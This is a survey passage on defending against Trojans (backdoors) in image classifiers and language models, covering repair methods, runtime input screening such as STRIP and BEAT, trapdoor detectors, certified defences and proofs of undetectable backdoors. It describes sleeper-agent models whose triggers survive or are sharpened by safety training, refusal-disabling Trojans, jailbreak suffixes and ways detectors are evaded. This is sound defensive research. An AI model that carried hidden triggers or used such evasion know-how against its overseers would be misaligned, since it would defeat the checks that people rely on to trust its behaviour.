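Niu and colleagues tested all four methods on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, again using a set of clean images about 5% the size of the training set. Before repair, the five Trojans worked on 86–100% of triggered images. The table shows the success rate after repair and, in the last row, the average drop in accuracy on clean images.

| Trigger | Unlearning with Neural Cleanse | I-BAU | Neuron pruning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
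|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.8% | 32.0% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Blended picture | 2.8% | 55.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Faint stripes | 1.1% | 6.2% | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Pattern that varies with the image | Failed | 29.0% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Slight warping of the image | Failed | 1.2% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Average accuracy lost, in points | 14.9 (first three rows) | 5.9 | 4.9 | 2.6 |

Adversarial fine-tuning did best overall, but its developers ran the comparison and may have tuned the rival methods less carefully. Even so, the I-BAU results show why independent re-tests matter. I-BAU's developers reported success against every Trojan in their main tests, which used images of about 32 by 32 pixels, but in this comparison three of five Trojans still worked at least 29% of the time after I-BAU. Unlearning with Neural Cleanse removed the three fixed triggers but reduced accuracy far more than it had on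 CIFAR-10, so a good result on small images is weak evidence about larger ones.

### Repairing language models

Adversarial training can hide a language model's Trojan instead of removing it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the "sleeper agents" experiments of Hubinger and colleagues, in which Trojans survived standard safety training, including adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better. Results from Neural Cleanse suggest a possible explanation, since the patterns it recovered often differed from the real trigger but still activated the Trojan. If adversarial training finds only such patterns, the model can lower its loss by learning to respond only to the exact trigger. Tests that use the same kind of pattern would then miss the Trojan.

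Latent adversarial training tries to avoid this problem by perturbing the model's internal activations instead of its text. If $f$ is the part of the model up to a chosen layer and $g$ is the rest, the training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\right].$$

The perturbation may reproduce a trigger's internal effect even if the search could never find the trigger's words. Activations are also continuous, so gradient steps work on them as they do on pixels.

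*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) applied latent adversarial training to five language models that gave harmful answers when a keyword appeared. The defender did not know the keyword and had only a rough idea of the behaviour, represented by a separate collection of harmful text. Training perturbed the activations at four layers and taught the model to prefer harmless answers despite the perturbations. It alternated with ordinary training on helpful answers to keep the process stable. The method worked well on all five models.

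A defender who knows roughly what to suppress has a large advantage. The choice of data can also determine whether perturbing a hidden layer helps. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) planted eight Trojans in a 7-billion-parameter chat model, poisoning 25 examples for each. With one dataset, perturbing a hidden layer removed the Trojans better than perturbing the token embeddings. With another dataset and the same Trojans, perturbing the embeddings worked better. A defender who doesn't know the Trojan could not tell in advance which dataset or layer to choose.

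Internal perturbations have been less successful at revealing the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the harmful action and wants to find the circumstances that cause it, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for fixed changes to the activations, called steering vectors, that made the model take the action, and then tried to identify the trigger from them. The method recovered the triggers of toy Trojans but failed in more realistic settings, possibly because a steering vector can force the action without imitating the step in which the model recognises the trigger.

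### Removing triggers that nobody has found

If several Trojans depend on the same internal mechanism, removing a known one might disable others. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this on six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had up to eight Trojans, which switched the output to French or German, made its sentiment positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or produced one of two fixed sentences. Each planted trigger was a sequence of three unusual words.

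They removed one Trojan at a time by inserting its trigger into 1% of a set of ordinary texts and training the model to continue as if the trigger were absent. This took 20 training steps totaling about 84 million tokens, far more clean data than the image repairs used, though such text is easy to obtain. They report no substantial loss on general benchmarks. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German Trojan or either of the letter-case Trojans also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers had no such effect, so forgetting during further training does not explain the suppression.

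The two fixed sentences were the exception. Removing other kinds of Trojan left them working almost every time, and removing one of them did not reliably remove the other. To look for an explanation, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each removal changed the activations in every part of the model. They then added up the differences between pairs of removals:

$$\text{distance}(i,j)=\sum_{\ell}\left|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}\right|,$$

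where $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ is the average change that removal $i$ makes in part $\ell$ on inputs with a given trigger. Removing one Trojan could suppress another when this distance was small.

Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless Trojans of their own and later remove them, in the hope of disabling an attacker's Trojans too. The exception is a serious problem for this plan, because making a coding agent run one particular command is more like making a model produce the fixed sentences than making it change language. The attacker's trigger may also look nothing like three unusual words.

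*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* provides more evidence of shared mechanisms. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In an 8-billion-parameter model, five features changed strongly for at least two of three known Trojans. The researchers then suppressed each of these features separately in models with Trojans they had not used to select the features. The table gives the reduction in attack success rate for the two most effective features.

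| Behaviour of the Trojan | Suppressing feature 25828 | Suppressing feature 33881 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses ordinary requests | 100% | 44% |
| Gives harmful advice for certain countries | 81% | 79% |
| Misjudges sentiment, planted by fine-tuning | 0% | 96% |
| Misjudges sentiment, planted by editing weights | 5% | 42% |

Neither feature worked well against every Trojan, and a defender would not know which to suppress. The Trojan planted by editing weights was the hardest to stop, and the more effective feature reduced its success by 42%. Finding the features also requires Trojaned models with known triggers. Suppressing a feature while the model runs leaves the weights unchanged, so the Trojan is still there. The same paper reports much lower attack success when the shared features are blocked during fine-tuning. This could help a developer who must train on untrusted data, but it prevents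 a Trojan from forming and does not repair a finished model.

### TrojAI's verdict

The TrojAI programme added a phase on repair in 2022. Its evaluators scored repairs of Trojaned classifiers by a measure they called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}.$$

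ASR is the attack success rate. For a clean model, the first factor is 1, so the score depends only on how much accuracy the repair preserves. For large language models, a general knowledge test replaces accuracy. Including clean models is useful because a defender will sometimes repair one after a false alarm. In a test on street-sign classifiers, a simple pruning method scored 0.52 for fidelity and left the clean models it repaired with an accuracy of 51%.

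The measure penalizes a surviving Trojan and lost accuracy equally. A repair that cuts attack success from 100% to 5% without harming accuracy scores 0.95. So does one that removes the Trojan completely but loses 5% of the original accuracy. An attacker who keeps trying the trigger would probably succeed against the first repaired model but not the second.

Some of the programme's teams developed repairs that don't involve searching for a trigger. One, SEAM, retrains the model on clean inputs with random labels until it loses both the Trojan and the ability to do its ordinary task. SEAM then restores that ability with a small set of correctly labelled examples. Reese and colleagues report that SEAM outperformed earlier defences on images and text, but they conclude that removing a Trojan without harming normal performance remains an unsolved problem. Repairs can reduce the threat, but a defender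 cannot be certain that they have removed the Trojan completely.

For the software company, replacing the suspect model is therefore safer than repairing it, provided that another model can do the job and comes from a source with a different history. Returning to the base model would not help if the Trojan came from poisoned pretraining text. If the company has to keep the model, it can first plant test Trojans in copies, including some that run a fixed command, then repair the copies and see which Trojans survive. It should test with the exact triggers it planted as well as with recovered ones, because otherwise a repair that blocks only the imitations recovered from the model would pass. It can then repair the original model, and should continue to limit what the agent can access.

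## Screening inputs while the model runs

A Trojan that survives every repair still does nothing until an input contains its trigger, and that input gives the defender the real trigger to examine. A screening system checks each input as it arrives and blocks the suspicious ones. It only has to decide whether each input makes the model behave oddly, rather than search through all possible patterns. Researchers had built many such detectors for adversarial examples before anyone tried them on Trojans.

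### Four detectors tested on both attacks

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?*, adapted four of these detectors to identify triggered inputs. They assumed the defender has white-box access to the model and 1,000 clean inputs.

Model mutation makes 100 copies of the model, adds random noise to some of the weights in each, and counts how many copies label the input differently from the original model. A little noise often changes the label of an adversarial example, but usually not that of a clean input. Jin and colleagues had to reverse the test to detect Trojans. They added enough noise to change the labels of most clean inputs, and flagged the inputs whose labels did not change.

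The activation-space method trains a simple classifier on each layer's activations, to guess the input's label from that layer alone. For a clean input, the guess rarely changes from one layer to the next. An adversarial or triggered image tends to resemble its original class in the early layers and the wrong class in later ones. If the guess changes at layer $i$ for a share $p_i$ of clean inputs, the score is

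$$\sum_{i:\,\text{change}}\log p_i+\sum_{i:\,\text{no change}}\log(1-p_i),$$

and the detector flags inputs with low scores. For example, if only 2% of clean inputs change at some layer, a change there lowers the score by 3.9, and no change lowers it by 0.02.

Kernel density estimation checks whether the input lies near clean inputs with the same predicted label $t$. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations in the last hidden layer and $X_t$ is the set of those clean inputs, the density is

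$$\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i\in X_t}\exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x_i)-\phi(x)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the influence of a clean input fades with distance. A low density is suspicious.

Local intrinsic dimensionality uses the distances $r_1\le\dots\le r_k$ from the input to its $k$ nearest neighbours among those clean inputs:

$$\text{LID}=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

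A high score makes an input suspicious. An input inside a cluster might have neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives a score of 1.7, while an input far outside it might have neighbours at 11, 12, 13 and 14, which gives 8.5.

Jin and colleagues used four image classifiers that had learned Trojans from poisoned training data. In the models for handwritten digits and traffic signs, the trigger was a small white square. The other two models classified photographs of 83 celebrities, and the trigger was a coloured square in one and a watermark spread over the whole image in the other. Attack success rates were between 97% and 100%. The adversarial examples came from an attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The table gives each detector's AUC, first for adversarial examples and then for triggered inputs.

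| Model | Model mutation | Activation space | Kernel density | Local dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.976 / 0.927 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.855 / 1.000 | 0.925 / 0.967 |
| Traffic signs | 0.939 / 0.818 | 0.850 / 0.963 | 0.795 / 0.993 | 0.907 / 0.993 |
| Faces, watermark | 0.849 / 0.808 | 0.945 / 0.957 | 0.780 / 0.709 | 0.851 / 0.759 |
| Faces, square | 0.925 / 0.965 | 0.945 / 0.949 | 0.808 / 0.996 | 0.829 / 0.877 |

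Jin and colleagues conclude that the detectors were more accurate on Trojans than on the adversarial examples they were built for. This held in 10 of the 16 comparisons, with one tie. Kernel density estimation improved the most, from an average AUC of 0.81 to 0.92. But model mutation did worse on Trojans in three of the four models. Three of the four detectors also did worse on the watermark trigger, so the advantage is clearest for small, solid triggers.

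They also tried universal adversarial perturbations and two subtler kinds of Trojan, one with a different trigger for each image and one whose trigger never appears in the training data. Local intrinsic dimensionality did best, with AUCs from 0.87 to 1.00, compared with 0.66 to 1.00 for kernel density estimation.

### Fragile and stable predictions

An adversarial attacker usually looks for the smallest change that works, so the altered image often ends up just across the boundary between two classes. A Trojan attacker needs the trigger to work on nearly every image and trains the model to respond to it, so a triggered image usually ends up well inside the target class's region.

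The linear classifier with an extra input shows the difference. The adversarial change raises a rejected case's score from −0.8 to 0.2, while the trigger raises it to 4.2. Suppose a typical clean case that the classifier accepts scores 1. A disturbance that lowers every score by 0.5 changes the answer only for the adversarial example. One that lowers every score by 2 also changes the answer for the clean case, but the triggered case still scores 2.2. A defender can therefore detect adversarial examples by checking which answers change under a weak disturbance, and triggered inputs by checking which answers stay the same under a strong one.

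This order usually holds in deep networks, but not always. Jin and colleagues found that some triggered inputs also changed label under heavy noise, which explains why model mutation performed less well on Trojans.

Detectors that rely on the fragility of adversarial examples fail on Trojans unless they are reversed to flag robust inputs instead of fragile ones. Feature squeezing, for example, simplifies an image, such as by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours, and checks whether the model's confidence changes. This removes many adversarial perturbations, but it left the triggers working, so the confidence barely changed. A detector that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input failed for the same reason.

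### Blending the input with other images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, used the stability of triggered inputs in a test that needs only black-box access, as long as the model reveals its class probabilities. The defender blends the incoming image with $N$ clean images, one at a time, and runs the model on each blend. Blending usually makes the model unsure about a clean image, but a trigger that overrides everything else in the image still produces its target. STRIP measures the model's uncertainty by the average entropy,

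$$H=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i},$$

where $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$ for blend $n$, and $M$ is the number of classes. It flags the input if $H$ is low.

In an invented example, a model chooses between "stop", "give way" and "speed limit", and a sticker makes it answer "speed limit". The defender blends each of four images separately with a clean stop sign and with a stop sign that has the sticker. The probabilities are in the order "stop", "give way", "speed limit".

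| Blended with | Clean sign | Entropy | Sign with sticker | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Image B | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 1.50 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Image C | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1.00 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Image D | 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 1.25 | | 0.08 |

With any threshold between 0.08 and 1.25, STRIP would pass the clean sign and flag the other.

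The formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend, not whether its labels differ between blends. If the model gave different labels to different blends, each with complete confidence, $H$ would be zero and STRIP would flag a clean input. This may be why STRIP did slightly worse on handwritten digits, where the average entropy of clean inputs was about 0.2, compared with about 1 on CIFAR-10.

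The defender can set the threshold without any triggered inputs, by measuring the entropy of clean inputs and choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate. In one CIFAR-10 model, the entropy of clean inputs had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so a threshold of 0.28 gave a false-alarm rate of about 1%. At that rate, STRIP missed none of the 2,000 triggered images in four of five tests on digits, objects and traffic signs. In the fifth, where the trigger was a small square on images of digits, it missed 1.85%.

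STRIP also handled two cases that had caused trouble for Neural Cleanse: large triggers and many targets. It caught every image whose trigger was a faint cartoon laid over the whole picture. In a model with ten triggers for ten different targets, it missed at most 0.1% of triggered images for any target, at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Neither case is a problem for STRIP because it doesn't reconstruct triggers or compare classes.

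STRIP can fail when a trigger works on only some classes of image. Gao and colleagues planted a trigger in a CIFAR-10 model that was meant to work on only seven of the ten classes. It succeeded on 98% of images from those classes, but on fewer than 20% of ships and trucks. The entropies of clean and triggered images then overlapped, so a defender without triggered examples could not have set a reliable threshold. Presumably the model had to recognise the original class as well as the trigger, and blending made the class harder to recognise. Triggers that vary from image to image could cause a similar problem if blending destroys them. An attacker who knows about STRIP can also train the model to give high-entropy predictions for blended images that contain the trigger. In tests on two datasets, however, this gave clean inputs an abnormal distribution of entropies, which a defender could have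 noticed.

### What screening costs

A scan of a finished model happens once, but a screening system must judge every input. If a coding agent reads 100 files and web pages during a task, and the screen has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, about 63% of such tasks would raise at least one false alarm. Someone has to review these alarms, or the agent has to work without the blocked material.

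One TrojAI team compared rejecting suspicious inputs with adjusting the model's activations so that it could still answer. The team trained a detector on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them Trojaned, to compare the activations for each input with those for 300 reference images. Reese and colleagues report that clean models had an accuracy of 91% with rejection and 98% with adjustment. In Trojaned models, the attack success rate was 20% with rejection and 7% with adjustment.

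Screening takes time as well. With ten blends per image, STRIP added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took just under 5. In tests by Jin and colleagues, model mutation took 230 to 440 milliseconds on models that needed less than 8 to make a prediction. Reese and colleagues warn that reducing false alarms often requires more complex methods, which may be too slow for real-time use. They suggest using a fast filter first and examining the rejected inputs more carefully offline. If any of those inputs contain the real trigger, the defender can also use them to repair the model.

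### Tests for language models

Text cannot be blended like images, but a defender can replace some of its words or combine it with other text. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extended STRIP's approach beyond images. Other tests look for words that do not fit. One of these, ONION, removes such words before the model reads the input, according to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026). ONION could catch a rare string, but probably not a file path in a request about code, where paths are normal.

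*Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BEAT, a four-step test for Trojans that make a chat model comply with harmful requests. Such a Trojan has no fixed output, because the answer depends on the request, so BEAT looks at the model's refusals, which are much more alike.

1. The defender chooses a harmful request that the model consistently refuses, to serve as a probe.
2. The defender runs the model on the probe several times and keeps the first few words of each answer.
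3. The defender adds the user's input to the probe and does the same again.
4. If the two sets of answers differ by more than a threshold, the defender treats the input as triggered.

To compare the answers, BEAT converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. With $K$ answers in each set, the difference is

$$D=\min_{\pi}\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}d\big(v_i,v'_{\pi(i)}\big),$$

where $v_i$ and $v'_i$ represent the answers without and with the user's input, $d$ is the distance between two answers, and $\pi$ is the way of pairing them that makes the total smallest. An ordinary input leaves the refusals almost unchanged, and so does a harmful one without a trigger. A trigger switches off the model's refusals, including its refusal of the probe.

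BEAT and STRIP both combine a suspect input with other material to see whether the input dominates the model's answer. STRIP flags a trigger when the answer doesn't change as expected, whereas BEAT flags one when the answer changes unexpectedly.

Across eight attacks and three language models, BEAT had an average AUC above 0.996. Yi and colleagues also tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model without a Trojan to comply with harmful requests. Some jailbreaks add the same adversarial suffix to many requests, so the suffix acts like a natural trigger. BEAT's average AUC on jailbreaks was above 0.96. But the software company could not rely on BEAT to protect its coding agent, because a Trojan that runs a harmful command during an ordinary task might not affect refusals.

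*DualSentinel* (2026) detects targeted attacks on black-box language models by looking for a temporary drop in entropy, much as STRIP uses low entropy for images. *STAR* (2026) monitors a model's reasoning to detect attacks that work through the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. Inspecting the weights cannot reveal these attacks, so screening is especially useful against them. In tests on four models, *STAR* took less than half a second per input.

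Who supplies the trigger also matters. *ConfGuard* (2025) distinguishes triggers that an attacker enters from common words that ordinary users type, unaware that the words set off propaganda or misinformation. In the second case, blocking the input and suspending the account would punish the victim.

### Trapdoors for adversarial attackers

Research on Trojans has also produced a defence against adversarial examples. As the linear classifier example showed, nearly all of an adversarial change can go towards exploiting a planted weakness. A defender who planted one on purpose could therefore detect attacks by watching for inputs that exploit it.

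Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, did this with deep networks. For each class $t$, they planted a Trojan of their own, which they called a trapdoor, with a trigger $\Delta_t$ made of five small, faint squares of random noise. They then recorded the trapdoor's signature, which is the average of the activations $g$ just before the output when the trigger is present:

$$S_t=\mathbb{E}_x\big[g(x+\Delta_t)\big].$$

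An attacker who follows the gradient towards class $t$ should find the trapdoor before any natural weakness, because the trapdoor is easier to reach. The adversarial example need not look like the trigger, but it should produce similar activations. When the model assigns an input $x'$ to class $t$, the defender calculates the cosine similarity between $g(x')$ and $S_t$, and flags the input if the similarity is above a threshold.

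Shan and colleagues tested six attacks, including PGD, on classifiers of digits, objects, traffic signs and faces. With a trapdoor for every class, the system detected at least 94% of adversarial examples at a 5% false-alarm rate. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.04 percentage points, even though the face classifier contained 1,283 trapdoors. The trapdoors do not make the model itself more robust. Without the detector, nearly all the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

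The trapdoors also stopped most adversarial examples from transferring from the original clean model. These examples worked on the version with trapdoors at most 3% of the time, so an attacker could not avoid the trapdoors just by working on a clean copy.

Neural Cleanse detected none of the trapdoors in models that had one for every class, because no class stood out from the others. This protects the defence from attackers looking for trapdoors, but it would also make the model harder for a customer to inspect. A customer who did find a trapdoor could not easily tell it from a malicious Trojan.

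Shan and colleagues proved that an adversarial example with activations close enough to the signature will succeed, but they did not prove that every successful attack must have such activations. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, defeated the basic version completely. Shan and colleagues responded by randomising the signatures, which restored only part of the protection.

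## What can be guaranteed and what cannot

Many defences against adversarial examples, including the trapdoors, failed against stronger attacks. This led some researchers to look for proofs, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). A certified defence has a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer. Researchers soon adapted such proofs to poisoned training data, but so far the proofs cover only very faint triggers or very little poison. Results from cryptography also show that some guarantees cannot be made.

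### Randomised smoothing

It is hard to prove anything about a large network directly. In 2019, exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. Randomised smoothing works for a network of any size because it does not analyse the network. It adds random noise to many copies of an image $x$, runs the model $f$ on each copy and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

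Here $c$ runs over the classes, and the noise $\eta$ shifts each pixel value independently by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose $f$ gives the most common answer with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every image closer to $x$ than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, $\Phi^{-1}$ is 1.28 and −1.28, so $R = 0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change a single pixel by 163 steps on the usual 255-point scale, or 1,000 pixels by 5 steps each, and stay within that radius.

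The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst case for a change of length $r$ is a model with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. Its probability for the leading class falls from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$. In the example, this probability reaches one half at $r = 0.64$. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

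In practice, the defender estimates the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, smoothed models had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, meaning 49% of their answers were correct and provably stable up to that distance. At a radius of 3, certified accuracy fell to 12%. The larger radius required more noise, which lowered ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%.

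The certificate also holds for a model with a Trojan, but it may not cover the trigger. For a linear classifier, smoothing doesn't change any answers, and the certified radius is the exact distance to the boundary. In the classifier with 1,000 ordinary inputs, the case that scored −3 has a radius of 9.5 without the extra input and 0.6 with it. The trigger changes the extra input by 1, which is more than 0.6, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

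### Adding noise to the training data

A Trojan attacker changes the training data as well as the input, so *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) applies smoothing to the training set. The developer makes many copies of the set, adds fresh noise to every image in each copy, trains a model on each copy and takes a vote among the models' predictions.

Suppose the attacker has added a pattern $\delta_i$ to training image $i$. The certificate holds if

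$$\sqrt{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2}<\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are now the probabilities that a model trained on a noisy copy gives the leading answer and the runner-up. The vote on a triggered input is then the same as it would have been without the patterns in the training images.

The right-hand side is the same as before, but the limit now applies to all the poisoned images together. If $r$ images carry the same pattern, its length must be less than $R/\sqrt{r}$. With $R = 0.64$ and 100 poisoned images, the limit is 0.064, which is equivalent to changing a single pixel by about 16 levels out of 255. A trigger that turns one black pixel white, much like the simplest trigger in *BadNets*, has a length of 1, which exceeds even the limit of 0.64 for a single poisoned image.

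Weber and colleagues tested triggers with a length of 0.1, enough to change one pixel by about 25 steps or four pixels by about 13 each. They used 1,000 models each for digits and CIFAR-10, and 200 for a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The last two columns of the table count only triggered images that fooled an ordinary model.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, RAB | Triggered images classified correctly by RAB | Correct and certified |
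|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93% | 93% | 40–41% | 23–24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59–61% | 57% | 43% | 24–25% |
| ImageNet subset | 93–95% | 92% | 30–39% | 9–16% |

A filter with no guarantee, which clusters the network's activations to find suspicious training images, did better than RAB on digits (57–64%) but worse on CIFAR-10 (27–31%). The researchers also fine-tuned pretrained weights on only 0.1% of the digit and CIFAR-10 training sets, or about 50 to 60 images each.

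The certificate does not cover the harm that the attacker's false labels do by themselves, because it compares training with and without the patterns but keeps those labels in both cases. It also offers no protection if the pretrained weights already contain a Trojan, because it takes those weights as given. RAB is therefore mainly useful to a developer who trusts the starting weights and the labels and expects very faint triggers.

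### Letting separately trained models vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, assumed a limit on the number of poisoned examples instead of their size. Their method divides the training data into $k$ parts, trains a separate model on each part and returns the answer with the most votes. A fixed function of each example's content determines its part, so adding or removing one example affects only one part and changes at most one vote.

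If the winning class has $n_A$ votes and the runner-up has $n_B$, the answer withstands

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_A-n_B-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

additions or removals. Ties go to the class with the lower number, so $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose. Suppose 250 models vote, and the leading classes get 160 and 70 votes. In the worst case, each poisoned example moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, and 45 of them produce a tie at 115. The original answer therefore withstands 45 poisoned examples if it wins ties, and 44 if it does not.

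Altering an existing example counts as removing it and adding another, because the altered version may go into a different part and affect a second model. A lead of 160 to 70 therefore withstands 45 added images but only 22 altered ones.

The table gives the number of additions or removals at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified. The training time is the total for all the models on one graphics processor. A developer can shorten it by training the models in parallel.

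| Dataset | Models | Clean accuracy | Additions or removals withstood | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |

More models allow a larger lead, but each one learns from less data. On CIFAR-10, the average accuracy of a single model fell from 56% with 50 models to 35% with 250, so the larger ensemble withstood less poison. Every prediction also requires running all the models.

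A guarantee that covers nine images out of 50,000 offers little protection. The *Narcissus* attack altered 25, which counts as 50 changes. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting protects against a Trojan only if the trigger would fail on a model trained without poison. The *Narcissus* trigger resembles a universal perturbation, so it may fall outside the guarantee altogether.

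Voting would be even harder to use for language models. Souly and colleagues planted a Trojan with 250 documents. The winning answer would need a lead of at least 500 votes to withstand 250 added documents, so the developer would have to train at least 500 models, each on a small fraction of the text.

The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs $n$ clean examples to predict accurately, a training set of $N$ examples can withstand only about $N/n$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If so, voting among models is already within a constant factor of optimal, provided the models learn from their data as efficiently as possible. Better certificates would then have to come mainly from models that need fewer examples.

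Guarantees are much stronger if the attacker can change only the labels. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applied smoothing to the labels and certified half of CIFAR-10's test images against 175 false labels. Levine and Feizi increased this to 392, with a clean accuracy of 89%, by training each model in an ensemble on all the images but only its own share of the labels. However, these guarantees don't cover an attacker who adds a trigger to the training images.

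Recent work has tightened these certificates. They are usually calculated by assuming that one false label is enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many false labels it takes to change each model's vote. With this method and robust models, splitting the training data into a few parts gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into many. The calculation applies to sufficiently wide networks and covers only false labels. For Trojans, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) bases its guarantees on differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a result. An early proof for randomised smoothing also used differential privacy.

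### Trojans that no efficient test can find

All of these training certificates require control over training, which a company that downloads a finished model does not have. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can prove that certain finished models are clean.

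"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" compares an honest training algorithm with a dishonest one that also produces a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the dishonestly trained model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. The Trojan is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds of model apart noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. The paper proves separate results for black-box and white-box testers.

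| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester sees | The model's answers to any inputs the tester tries | The weights and the training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer of random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard, or the planted clique problem is hard |
| Can others copy the trigger after seeing it used? | No | Yes |

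A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, so do digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The black-box Trojan treats part of the input as a signature on the rest and changes the model's answer only if the signature is valid. A tester could find the linear classifier's Trojan by setting the extra input to 1, but nobody can find a valid signature by trial and error. Even a tester who reads the model's weights cannot find an input on which the model differs from the original, but might notice that it contains a signature check.

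The white-box Trojan is hard to detect even for someone who can inspect all of the network's weights. It applies to networks whose first layer has random weights and whose training adjusts only the next layer. The dishonest trainer draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern and does everything else honestly. For one kind of network, detecting the pattern would mean solving problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, whose difficulty keeps some modern encryption secure. For the other, it would mean solving the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of fully connected points in a random graph.

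Suppose an honest algorithm always produces classifiers without adversarial examples, but a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable Trojan that gives every input an adversarial example. No efficient test could then distinguish the robust classifiers from the Trojaned ones, so one that never certified a Trojaned classifier would have to refuse to certify the robust ones too. Randomised smoothing does not contradict this, because it certifies a new classifier built from the model, not the model itself.

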